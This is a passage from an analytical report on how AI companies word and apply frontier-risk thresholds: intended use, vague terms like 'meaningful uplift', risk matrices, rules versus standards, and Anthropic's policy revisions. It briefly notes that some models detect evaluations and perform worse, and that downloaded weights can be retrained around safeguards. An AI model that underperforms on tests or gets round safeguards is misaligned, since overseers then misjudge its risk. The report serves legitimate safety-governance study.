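An industry is only a rough description of a use, though. If a hospital used the same model to count clean towels, NVIDIA would still give it a 3 for healthcare, although a mistake would hardly matter. Intended use also indicates only how much harm a mistake would do, so staff have to test the model to find out how often it makes mistakes.

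Accidents are harder to predict when people use a model for something its developer didn't plan. For example, a nurse might explain a dose of medicine using a translation app made for tourists, which the developer may never have tested on medical language. A model's breadth is a useful warning of such accidents, because people have more opportunities to use a model in untested ways when it can do more kinds of task.

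NVIDIA tries to reduce this risk through its model cards. Staff record their assumptions about a model's use and its known limitations, so that customers can account for these when they build the model into a product. This can help a careful customer avoid an accident, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to cause harm.

### Deliberate misuse

A person who wants to misuse a model has no reason to respect its intended use. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals built its software to find medicines, and that was still its purpose when it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. A product plan also can't include a use that nobody at the company has thought of. The company's developers had not considered the danger before they were invited to the conference. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote.

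*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* makes a similar point about biological models more generally. The same model can help with a treatment or with making a virus more dangerous, and its intended use would be medical in both cases.

Most large AI companies don't consider a model's intended use in their thresholds for biological misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies mostly ask whether a model could give people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help in obtaining, producing or using a biological threat than the other resources available to them.

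Measuring how much a model helps beginners suits general models better than narrow tools. A tool that only experts can operate may give a beginner almost no help, even if it would be very useful to a trained weapons team. In May 2025, some of the companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, also had thresholds for help to experts, which are more likely to identify a dangerous narrow tool.

Intended use can still give assessors a clue. Software for designing medicines has to predict toxicity to avoid it, so assessors have good reason to check whether someone could use it to seek toxicity out. Naver's assessors might now overlook this clue, because Naver no longer treats biochemistry as a special field.

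### Hosted and downloadable models

A company can make intended use a better predictor of misuse by enforcing it. If it runs a model on its own servers, it can record how people use it, limit how many requests they make and block certain inputs and outputs. Simkin and colleagues list these controls for models that NVIDIA hosts. The researchers who described the toxic molecules also recommended that developers offer such models through a public interface and share the code and data only on request.

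The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, similarly proposes that developers of biological AI tools sort them by risk, offer different levels of access and check that users have a legitimate purpose. Under such a system, the user's purpose matters more than the developer's.

Most of these controls stop working once people can download a model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may then be able to train the model further or connect it to other tools in ways that get around its safeguards.

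A hosted model and a downloadable copy of it can therefore have the same generality and intended use but pose very different risks of misuse. Neither Naver's matrices nor NVIDIA's three ratings directly account for this. G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* does so in its four security levels, mentioning open-source release only at the lowest, which is for models with no significant security risks.

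### Which risks each question suits

Naver and NVIDIA each use a single scale for several kinds of risk, but no one question predicts all of them:

| Kind of risk | Most useful question | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An accident while people use a product as planned | What is the product for? | How often the model makes mistakes |
| An accident in a use that nobody planned | How many kinds of task can the model do? | Which unplanned uses people will choose, and how serious a mistake would be |
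| Deliberate misuse | What can the model do, alone and with tools, and who can get it? | How many people will try to misuse it |

A model's purpose and breadth, which staff can take from a product plan, are most useful for deciding which tests to run. A drug-discovery tool needs tests for toxic molecules even if it can do nothing else, while a general model needs tests in every field where the company fears serious harm. If staff skip the tests because a model has a harmless purpose or a narrow scope, they could miss another dangerous tool like the one at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals.

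## Why "high" and "low" leave borderline cases open

Tests can show what a model does, but someone still has to decide whether the result counts as "high". Suppose a trial finds that biology students complete 24% of the laboratory tasks on their own and 30% with a model's help. Two assessors could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the help is "meaningful".

People tend to call a threshold vague when this happens, but they use the same word for four different faults:

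| Fault | What goes wrong | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases | A word applies by degrees and has no exact limit | "Meaningful uplift", in Microsoft's 2026 framework | A decision about where to draw the line |
| Ambiguity | The words have two or more distinct meanings | A high "need" for guardrails, before or after engineers add them, in Naver's 2024 framework | A choice between the meanings |
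| Missing criteria | No rule covers the case | A task that takes one day, when Microsoft mentions only "a few hours" and "multiple days" | A new rule |
| Ignorance of the facts | Nobody yet knows what the model can do | A model for which OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical abilities | More testing |

More testing can fix only a lack of facts about the model. The other problems are in the wording, so they would remain even if an assessor knew everything about the model. A phrase can also have several problems at once. For example, "meaningful uplift" has no exact limit, and it is also ambiguous unless the company specifies what to compare the model with.

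### Doubts that testing can settle

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

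*Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests that OpenAI then ran. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks, but the flaws in that test may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September.

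The threshold's wording was the same in both months, and only OpenAI's knowledge of the model had changed. The September post describes expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system. But no test can determine whether success against these shows that a model could break into "many" systems, so some judgment was still needed after the tests.

When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the biological risk from its models falls in a "zone of ambiguity". It said the models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

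Anthropic attributes borderline cases to the immature science of model evaluation. Better science would help, but it would not settle every case, because Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make a weapon. Even if a perfect trial found success rates of 24% without the model and 30% with it, the company would still have to decide whether that difference counted as significant help.

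### Doubts that new wording can settle

A company can remove an ambiguity by choosing one of the meanings. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that causes "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. If progress would fall to half its usual pace without AI tools but stays steady with them, it is twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this case would not cross the threshold, because a steady pace might simply continue, and the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement.

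A footnote clarifies another ambiguous phrase, "double the rate of progress". If improvements in computing power and efficiency together normally multiply developers' effective resources by 9 in a year, doubling that rate could mean multiplying them by 18. Anthropic instead means fitting two years of growth into one, which multiplies them by 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic had already revised this threshold in April 2026 and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July wording still depends on matters of degree, such as whether it is plausible that automated research is "substantially" responsible for the doubling.

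Missing criteria are often easier to fix than vague words. Microsoft rates a model's autonomy as low if it can do a few basic tasks that take a person less than an hour, medium if it can do tasks that take a few hours, and high if it can do a range of tasks that take several days. A model that can do tasks that take up to a day, but no longer, has no obvious level. Microsoft could fix this with one sentence, but only an exact definition would remove the borderline cases of "meaningful".

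### A series of models with no first "high" one

Imagine 101 models, numbered from 0 to 100. Model 0 gives students no help with dangerous laboratory work. Each later model raises their success rate by half a percentage point more than the one before, so Model 100 raises it by 50 points. Everyone knows these figures exactly. The following argument then seems to show that none of the models is high-risk:

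- **Starting point:** Model 0 is not high-risk.
- **Small-step rule:** If a model is not high-risk, then the next one, which adds only half a point, is not high-risk either.
- **Conclusion:** Model 100 is not high-risk.

The starting point is true and the small-step rule is hard to deny, but applying the rule a hundred times leads to a plainly false conclusion. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because the ancient version was about adding grains of sand one at a time. The argument also works in reverse, leading from the fact that Model 100 is high-risk to the false conclusion that Model 0 is too.

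The argument works even when everyone knows the exact figures, so the problem doesn't come from the difficulty of measuring them. In practice, a company could not tell neighbouring models apart, because it would need a trial with more than 100,000 students in each group to reliably detect a rise from 25% to 25.5%.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the small-step rule. Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that it fails at one exact point, but that nobody can know where it is. On this view, people's use of the word "high" gives it a sharp boundary, but in a way too complex for anyone to trace. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that ordinary speech could set the boundary at Model 37 rather than Model 38.

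In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine starts from the idea that people could make a vague word precise in many acceptable ways. "Model 90 is high-risk" is true because it is true under all of them. If "Model 30 is high-risk" is true under some and false under others, it is neither true nor false. Every acceptable way puts a cut-off somewhere, so the small-step rule is false. The drawback is that, oddly, it is true that some model is the first high-risk one, but not true of any particular model.

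Others hold that truth comes in degrees, an approach that Joseph Goguen developed in *The Logic of Inexact Concepts* (1969). "Model 30 is high-risk" might be 0.3 true. Each use of the small-step rule is almost perfectly true, but the small losses of truth add up over a hundred uses. Critics reply that this leaves a similar problem, because someone has to explain why the degree is 0.3 and not 0.31.

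Delia Graff Fara's *Shifting Sands* (2000) gives a more psychological explanation. When people consider two very similar things together, they apply the same word to both, so the boundary never falls between the two they are comparing. Staff at an AI company who compare each model only with the one before it may therefore find every improvement too small to matter, and could reach Model 100 without raising the tier. Comparing every model with one fixed baseline makes this less likely.

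None of these theories gives an assessor a way to find the boundary by studying the models. Williamson thinks that the boundary exists but that nobody can locate it, and Fine thinks the meaning of a word like "high" leaves it open. A company that wants a sharp line therefore has to choose one, as legislators did when they set the voting age at 18.

Such a choice can still be good or bad. If the company drew the line at a rise of 15 percentage points, a line at 14 or 16 would fit the word "high" equally well, but a line at 49 would count clearly dangerous models as safe. The company can defend its choice by explaining how it weighed the harm from releasing a dangerous model against the benefits lost by restricting a harmless one. Learning more about the models would not replace this explanation, because it concerns the company's priorities.

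Vague words cause little trouble when few cases are near the boundary. But AI companies often improve their models gradually, so a company whose models go from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous will probably release some borderline ones in between.

### "Some", "meaningful" and "significant" help

Capability thresholds are closer to actual danger than Naver's and NVIDIA's questions about use and generality, but they have the same trouble with words of degree. The four levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Microsoft's February 2026 framework are a good example:

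| Level | What the model does | What Microsoft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't answer, or gives only information that is already public | Its ordinary rules for AI products |
| Medium | Gives an expert "some assistance" in developing a known threat | Its ordinary rules for AI products |
| High | Gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert with a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person with a known one | Further review and safeguards |
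| Critical | Gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert with a "highly dangerous" novel threat, or "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person with a known one | Further review and safeguards |

Parts of this are fairly definite. An expert has a PhD-level education in a related field, and a medium-skilled person might have a science or engineering education. Assessors could usually agree whether a threat is known or novel. With these distinctions, they can settle many cases without interpreting "meaningful".

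Words of degree such as "some" and "meaningful" matter most for a science graduate working on a known threat. If a model gives the graduate meaningful uplift, it is at the high level and Microsoft must add safeguards. If it gives the graduate only some assistance, none of the four descriptions clearly fits. The model does more than repeat public information, so it is not at the low level, but the medium level mentions only experts, who may already know everything the model told the graduate. An assessor would probably choose "medium", which requires no special safeguards.

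In its May 2026 framework, which has the same title as Microsoft's, OpenAI uses three tiers for these weapons. Tier 1 covers models that give experts "minor uplift", and Tier 2 covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Tier 2 repeats the wording of the "High" threshold in the company's separate Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

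OpenAI gives assessors examples for each tier, but some of them overlap. The Tier 1 examples include troubleshooting "common failure modes" and giving step-by-step instructions with specific parameters, while the Tier 2 examples include detailed information that enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting". If a model helps a student work out why an experiment failed, one assessor could cite the Tier 1 example and another the Tier 2 example.

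The three companies also compare a model with different things:

| Framework | Who receives the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | A medium-skilled person, such as a science graduate | "Meaningful uplift" | Tools and information available now, including downloadable models |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
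| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" | Not stated for known weapons |

Suppose science graduates complete 10% of a set of laboratory tasks with the tools of 2021, 25% with models that anyone can download today, and 28% with a company's new model. The new model nearly triples their 2021 success rate, so an assessor at OpenAI could easily call its help meaningful. An assessor at Microsoft, who would also consider what graduates can already do with today's tools, might see a rise of only three percentage points and disagree. Anthropic's assessor would have to choose a baseline, though for novel weapons Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

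Microsoft's baseline shows how much difference a new model makes today, but the baseline rises as other companies release better models, so the same model will later seem less dangerous. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together if each measures risk relative to its competitors.

The companies seem to agree more than they do because they use similar words. The Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus emerging on biological threats, under which a model's help must "meaningfully" reduce the expertise, resources or time that beginners need. But the companies have not agreed on how large a reduction counts as meaningful.

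Before release, OpenAI tests its models against numerical performance levels set in advance. A model that reaches one of these levels may have crossed a threshold, but the final verdict is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This may be less exact than European regulators want, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, calls for "measurable" risk tiers.

OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. A company could likewise put all borderline models in the higher tier. This is a sensible precaution, but it creates a new boundary between clearly low-risk and borderline models that is no sharper than the old one.

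The wording could matter in court, too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that the legal meaning of a violation is unclear. If a company released a model without safeguards because it judged the uplift "some" rather than "meaningful", it would be hard to prove that the company broke its promise. In the same assessment, all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

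### How people interpret "likely"

Psychologists have spent decades studying how people interpret words for probability. Many of their experiments use reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, because the IPCC gives these words official numerical meanings. For example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

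According to Dialogue Earth, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers in an early experiment to read sentences from IPCC reports. The volunteers' interpretations often differed from the official meanings, and giving them the table of those meanings helped only slightly. A later study covered about 10,000 people in 24 countries. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% interpreted the words as the IPCC intended, and this rose to 40% when they also saw the numbers. People tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

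The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises research showing that people give the same word very different numbers, that the ranges for different words overlap, and that some people reverse the intended order of two words. If the same happens with risk tiers, one assessor could rate a model "moderate" and another could rate it "high".

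Professional training does not guarantee agreement on what such words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports a study in Scotland in which researchers asked avalanche forecasters and the people who use their forecasts what probabilities they attached to the scale's words. The two groups gave similar averages, but users' answers for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. Of the 19 forecasters, 10 thought "likely" meant 50% or less, and one put it at 8%.

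The researchers suggest that some forecasters may regard even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high. AI assessors could reason similarly. Many people would call a 1% chance of rain low but a 1% chance of a catastrophe high. An assessor who rates only the probability may therefore choose a different word from one who also considers the harm.

The meaning of probability terms also varies between languages and organisations. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations of the IPCC's probability terms were further from the official meanings, and varied more, than British readers' interpretations. In the scales that *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares, the IPCC calls a 97% probability "very likely", but the European Food Safety Authority uses "very likely" only up to 95%.

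*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews in which people differed in how they interpreted a word, but each person interpreted it in much the same way each time. Other studies, however, found that one person's interpretation can change with the context. If the same two executives always assign a company's tiers, they might therefore apply "high" quite consistently, while outsiders reading the framework would expect different verdicts.

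Putting numbers beside probability words helps readers interpret them as intended. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested 924 people on the words that American intelligence agencies use. Readers' interpretations matched the official meanings 66% of the time when numbers appeared in brackets after each word, compared with 32% when there were no numbers. Letting readers open a table of meanings helped much less. At an IPCC meeting, Budescu (2016) recommended also letting authors narrow the standard range when the evidence allows, for example from 60–85% to 65–75%.

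These experiments tested words for probability, so agreement about "meaningful uplift" could be higher or lower. But assessors have less to guide them in interpreting a company's threshold, because "likely" refers to a scale from 0% to 100%, while Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic do not specify a scale for "meaningful" or "significant" help.

### When a risk matrix ranks the greater danger lower

A risk matrix combines two ratings, usually for probability and severity, into one colour or label. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give a lower rating to a greater risk even if assessors rate every hazard correctly.

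In one possible matrix, a hazard's probability is "high" if it is at least 10% a year, and its loss is "high" if it is at least $100 million. The hazard is green if both ratings are low, amber if one is high, and red if both are high.

| | Yearly probability | Loss | Average yearly loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 9% (low) | $90 million (low) | $8.1 million | Green |
| Hazard B | 11% (high) | $1 million (low) | $110,000 | Amber |

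Hazard A costs more than 70 times as much in an average year, but a company that followed the colours would deal with Hazard B first. This happens because a cutoff in the matrix falls between 9% and 11%, while $1 million and $90 million are in the same category.

Cox found that this happens most when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe hazards tend to be rare. In one of his examples, both scales run from 0 to 1, ratings above 0.5 are high, and every hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. The risk is the probability multiplied by the severity:

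| Probability | Severity | Risk | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Amber |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Green |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Amber |

Every green hazard in this example is riskier than every amber one, so a company would do better choosing at random than following the colours. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless". AI risks often follow a similar pattern, since chatbots make small mistakes every day but would contribute to a catastrophe very rarely, if ever.

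Matrices also put very different hazards in the same cell. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

Some companies try to get finer distinctions by numbering the ratings and multiplying them. But a rank shows only the order of the categories, not the distance between them. Suppose the four ranks for yearly probability stand for 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the four ranks for harm stand for 10, 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million people:

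| | Probability | People harmed | Product of ranks | Average number harmed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard C | 0.1% (rank 2) | 10 million (rank 4) | 8 | 10,000 |
| Hazard D | 1% (rank 3) | 100,000 (rank 3) | 9 | 1,000 |

Hazard D gets the higher score, although Hazard C would harm ten times as many people on average. The ranking also depends on arbitrary numbering. If the company numbered the top category of harm 5 instead of 4, the categories would stay in the same order, but Hazard C would score 10 and rank above Hazard D. NVIDIA's hazard formula adds and multiplies numbers of this kind, so it can produce the same sort of reversal.

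Cox advised companies to use matrices cautiously and explain the judgments behind them, not to abandon them. His proofs don't apply directly to Naver's 2024 matrix, because an assessor can't multiply generality by the need for guardrails. The 2026 matrix rates impact but not probability, so two services that could do equally serious harm get the same tier even if one is a thousand times more likely to do it.

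### How many real AI systems are hard to classify

The best-known count of unclear cases concerns the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act. In 2023, before the EU had adopted the final text, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit organisation, tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies were using or could use. It published the results in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023):

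| Classification | Share of the 106 systems |
|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% |
| Low-risk | 42% |
| Unclear | 40% |

The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been between 18% and 58%. Many of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety. The institute did not choose the systems at random, so the figures may not apply to AI systems in general. They also concern legal categories based on use, so a framework for catastrophic risks might leave more or fewer cases unclear. Still, the EU's draft listed specific uses in some detail, while assessors using Naver's 2024 matrix had little more to go on than the words "general", "special", "low" and "high".

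The unclear cases probably had several causes. An assessor might not know exactly how a company uses a system, which more information would resolve. The assessor might also be unsure whether a system that only sorts job applications into folders legally counts as one that selects candidates, which requires a ruling.

The final Act settled some of these questions but introduced new words of degree. A system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no "significant" risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance by February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission published a draft in May.

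Examples can settle many cases without a definition of "narrow" or "significant", because an assessor can compare a new system with the most similar example. If the Commission classified the folder-sorting system as low-risk and a system that ranks applicants as high-risk, most recruitment tools would be easy to classify. But a tool that sorts applications into folders labelled "strong", "average" and "weak" would still fall between the two.

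## Choosing between qualitative and quantitative thresholds

A company can settle borderline cases by replacing a qualitative threshold with a quantitative one, such as a 15-point rise in students' success rate at dangerous laboratory work. Most companies have kept qualitative thresholds for good reasons, but they also interpret those thresholds themselves, which leaves outsiders with little to check.

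### Why companies keep the words

Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while experts are still learning how to assess frontier AI. Suppose it had promised in 2024 to treat a model as high-risk if it answered 80% of the questions on a particular biology test. If later models reached that score by recalling published answers, staff would have to restrict models that are no help in a laboratory or break the promise. With a qualitative threshold such as "meaningful uplift", assessors can switch to a better test.

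Microsoft uses numerical thresholds to decide which fine-tuned models to screen and how often to repeat the screening. It uses qualitative thresholds only to classify the models that show frontier capabilities. Mistakes in that classification would do the most harm, so careful judgement is most useful there, but a company also has the most reason there to prefer a convenient answer.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability thresholds as a compromise, since they are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than training compute. Aviation regulators set limits on the probability of a catastrophe, but AI developers can't yet do so because they lack records of past failures and their models may fail in ways nobody has seen.

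This is an argument against stating the yearly risk as a number. It doesn't show that a capability threshold has to be in words, because a company could state a capability as a success rate on a set of tasks. The Forum's members are also the companies that stricter thresholds would bind.

Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA believe that a model's use, capabilities and autonomy are "a more effective proxy for risk" than the amount of computing power used to train it. The Frontier Model Forum partly supports this view, warning that a compute threshold can miss small models with dangerous abilities and give assessors too many large, harmless ones to review. A model that designs molecules and was trained with little compute would fall below such a threshold, but NVIDIA's scale puts it at level 3.

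Simkin and colleagues give no data comparing the two proxies, though, and a company could use numbers other than compute. Their scale might be better than a compute threshold but worse than testing what a model can do. They also argue that NVIDIA makes too many kinds of model to prescribe the same safeguards for all of them. That is a good reason for flexibility at a company whose products range from object detectors to large language models, but a weaker one at a company that releases a few similar chatbots a year.

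### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic has the longest experience with qualitative capability thresholds. Its original 2023 policy linked them to "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. The company described the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined until it knew more. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act.

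Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguity.** Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but staff could not tell whether they had passed it.
- **Politics.** Governments had acted slowly on AI safety and had become more interested in competitiveness.
- **Cost.** One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the highest levels called for. RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model's weights against the most capable state attackers.

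Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its industry recommendations still include capability thresholds. A developer whose model crosses one should make "a strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but Anthropic no longer prescribes a fixed set of safeguards for each level. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

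Ambiguous thresholds worked reasonably well inside Anthropic. When staff were unsure whether a model had crossed one, they applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as they did for the third level in May 2025. The thresholds worked much less well for communicating risk to others, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous can't easily convince a government that it is. Although Anthropic's experience supports flexible thresholds, it is also evidence against vague ones.

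A numerical cut-off would have resolved the ambiguity if the wording had caused it. Anthropic mostly blames the tests, and a cut-off doesn't help if the test doesn't measure the danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges the drawback that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

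Even so, version 3.4 contains several numbers. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars, and expertise that only hundreds of people in the world have. These figures reduce disagreement but don't remove it, because two assessors can picture the same well-funded team and still disagree about whether a model could "functionally substitute" for the specialist the team lacks.

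The risk reports also rely heavily on words to describe likelihood. The main misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised around claims that use phrases such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which readers tend to interpret differently. Anthropic nonetheless says on its policy updates page that the reports "quantify risk" across its released models.

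Critics have objected more to changes in what Anthropic commits to do when a model reaches a threshold than to how the thresholds are worded. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3.0 removed the company's commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, lacks a strong safety argument and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It makes weaker commitments in other situations. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the earlier text had read as an unconditional promise and that the change was "massive".

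GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic. It concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make promises it would not keep, but warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The dispute is a reminder that a company could define "high" risk precisely but promise nothing about high-risk models, or firmly promise to withhold them but leave "high" undefined.

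### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice, between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, distinguishes them by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, for example by setting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a court decides afterwards what a standard requires, such as a ban on driving at "excessive" speed.

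A threshold can contain a number and still work as a standard. Naver's sixfold trigger did, because after the new model existed, someone still had to decide what to measure.

Kaplow mainly argued that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to use. To write a rule, lawmakers have to study the problem and choose the line. Under a standard, drivers must guess what a court will think, and the court must work out the answer in each case. Rules therefore usually take less work overall when the same situation arises often, and standards take less when cases are rare or very different from one another.

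The same calculation works for AI models. Suppose a company could spend $3 million on designing a test with a cut-off and then $100,000 on applying it to each model. Alternatively, it could spend $500,000 on writing a qualitative threshold and $600,000 per model on experts who interpret it:

| Models assessed | Test with a cut-off | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.3 million | $2.3 million |
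| 5 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 10 | $4.0 million | $6.5 million |

These figures are invented, but they show why the speed of AI progress favours standards. The test is cheaper only if the company can use it on more than five models. If models improve so quickly that the test is too easy after three, the company must pay for a new one before the first has saved it any money. Microsoft has this problem with its screening benchmarks, which it must replace once the best models score too well on them.

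Developers can also evade rules and standards in different ways. If the limit is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a developer can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵. If the limit is a test score, the developer can make less effort to bring out the model's full ability, or choose a favourable version of the test. A court applying a standard can still ask whether the conduct was dangerous, despite such tactics.

Vague standards can be harder to game than numbers in law, but that depends on having a court to apply them. In most company frameworks, the same company writes the threshold, builds the model and decides whether the model has crossed it. This makes vague standards easier to game than numbers, because the company can interpret them in its own favor. Anthropic seems to agree in part, because it thinks the best way to apply its industry recommendations is for third parties to judge whether each developer's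 safety argument is good enough.

### The case for numbers

Numerical requirements make a company's lapses easier to see. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, which anyone could have confirmed from the dates. The company also reported that some evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques". That lapse is probably more important, but staff needed expertise and access to the tests to notice it.

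Anthropic responded to the late evaluations by extending the evaluation interval to six months, arguing that rushing tests makes them worse. A critic could say that the company relaxed its standard after failing to meet it. Both views are reasonable, and people can debate them only because the old and new intervals are public.

When a company removes a number from a threshold, outsiders can no longer use it to check whether a model has crossed that threshold. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Version 2.0 had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". DeepMind also merged two cybersecurity thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into a single definition without them. It may have learned that the figures were poor guides,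 but it didn't justify the changes clearly enough for outsiders to tell whether that was the reason or whether it was weakening the framework. xAI also removed numerical thresholds between its draft and final frameworks, after releasing a model that exceeded the draft's figures for cybersecurity.

A quantitative threshold also helps a company decide how good its safeguards must be. If the company will accept at most one successful dangerous request per thousand attempts, its engineers have a target and can show whether they have met it, whereas they can't tell when the safeguards are good enough if the risk only has to be "acceptable".

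But the usefulness of a quantitative threshold depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum describes a problem it calls "risk creep", which arises when companies compare each model with whatever is already available. Suppose a company restricts any model that raises students' success rate at dangerous laboratory work by more than five percentage points over existing models. Six models in a row could each add four points without crossing the threshold, raising the success rate by 24 points in total. A fixed baseline prevents this, but the Forum objects that a company that keeps one may lose ground to competitors that do not.

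Test results may also be misleading. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. Some models can detect when they are being tested. If a model does worse on a dangerous task because it recognises the test, even an exact cut-off will put it in the wrong tier.

### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

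The fullest attempt to measure how definite company frameworks are is the assessment by Stelling and colleagues for SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management. The researchers took their 65 criteria from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave equal weight to each of the four groups of criteria. The group for analysing and evaluating risks, which includes thresholds and risk tolerance, has its own column here:

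| Company | Overall score | Analysing and evaluating risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

Meta scored highest for defining its risk tolerance, but with only 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None of the twelve companies stated a tolerance that combined the size of a harm with its probability. OpenAI came close to specifying the size by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't say how likely such a harm could be before it became unacceptable.

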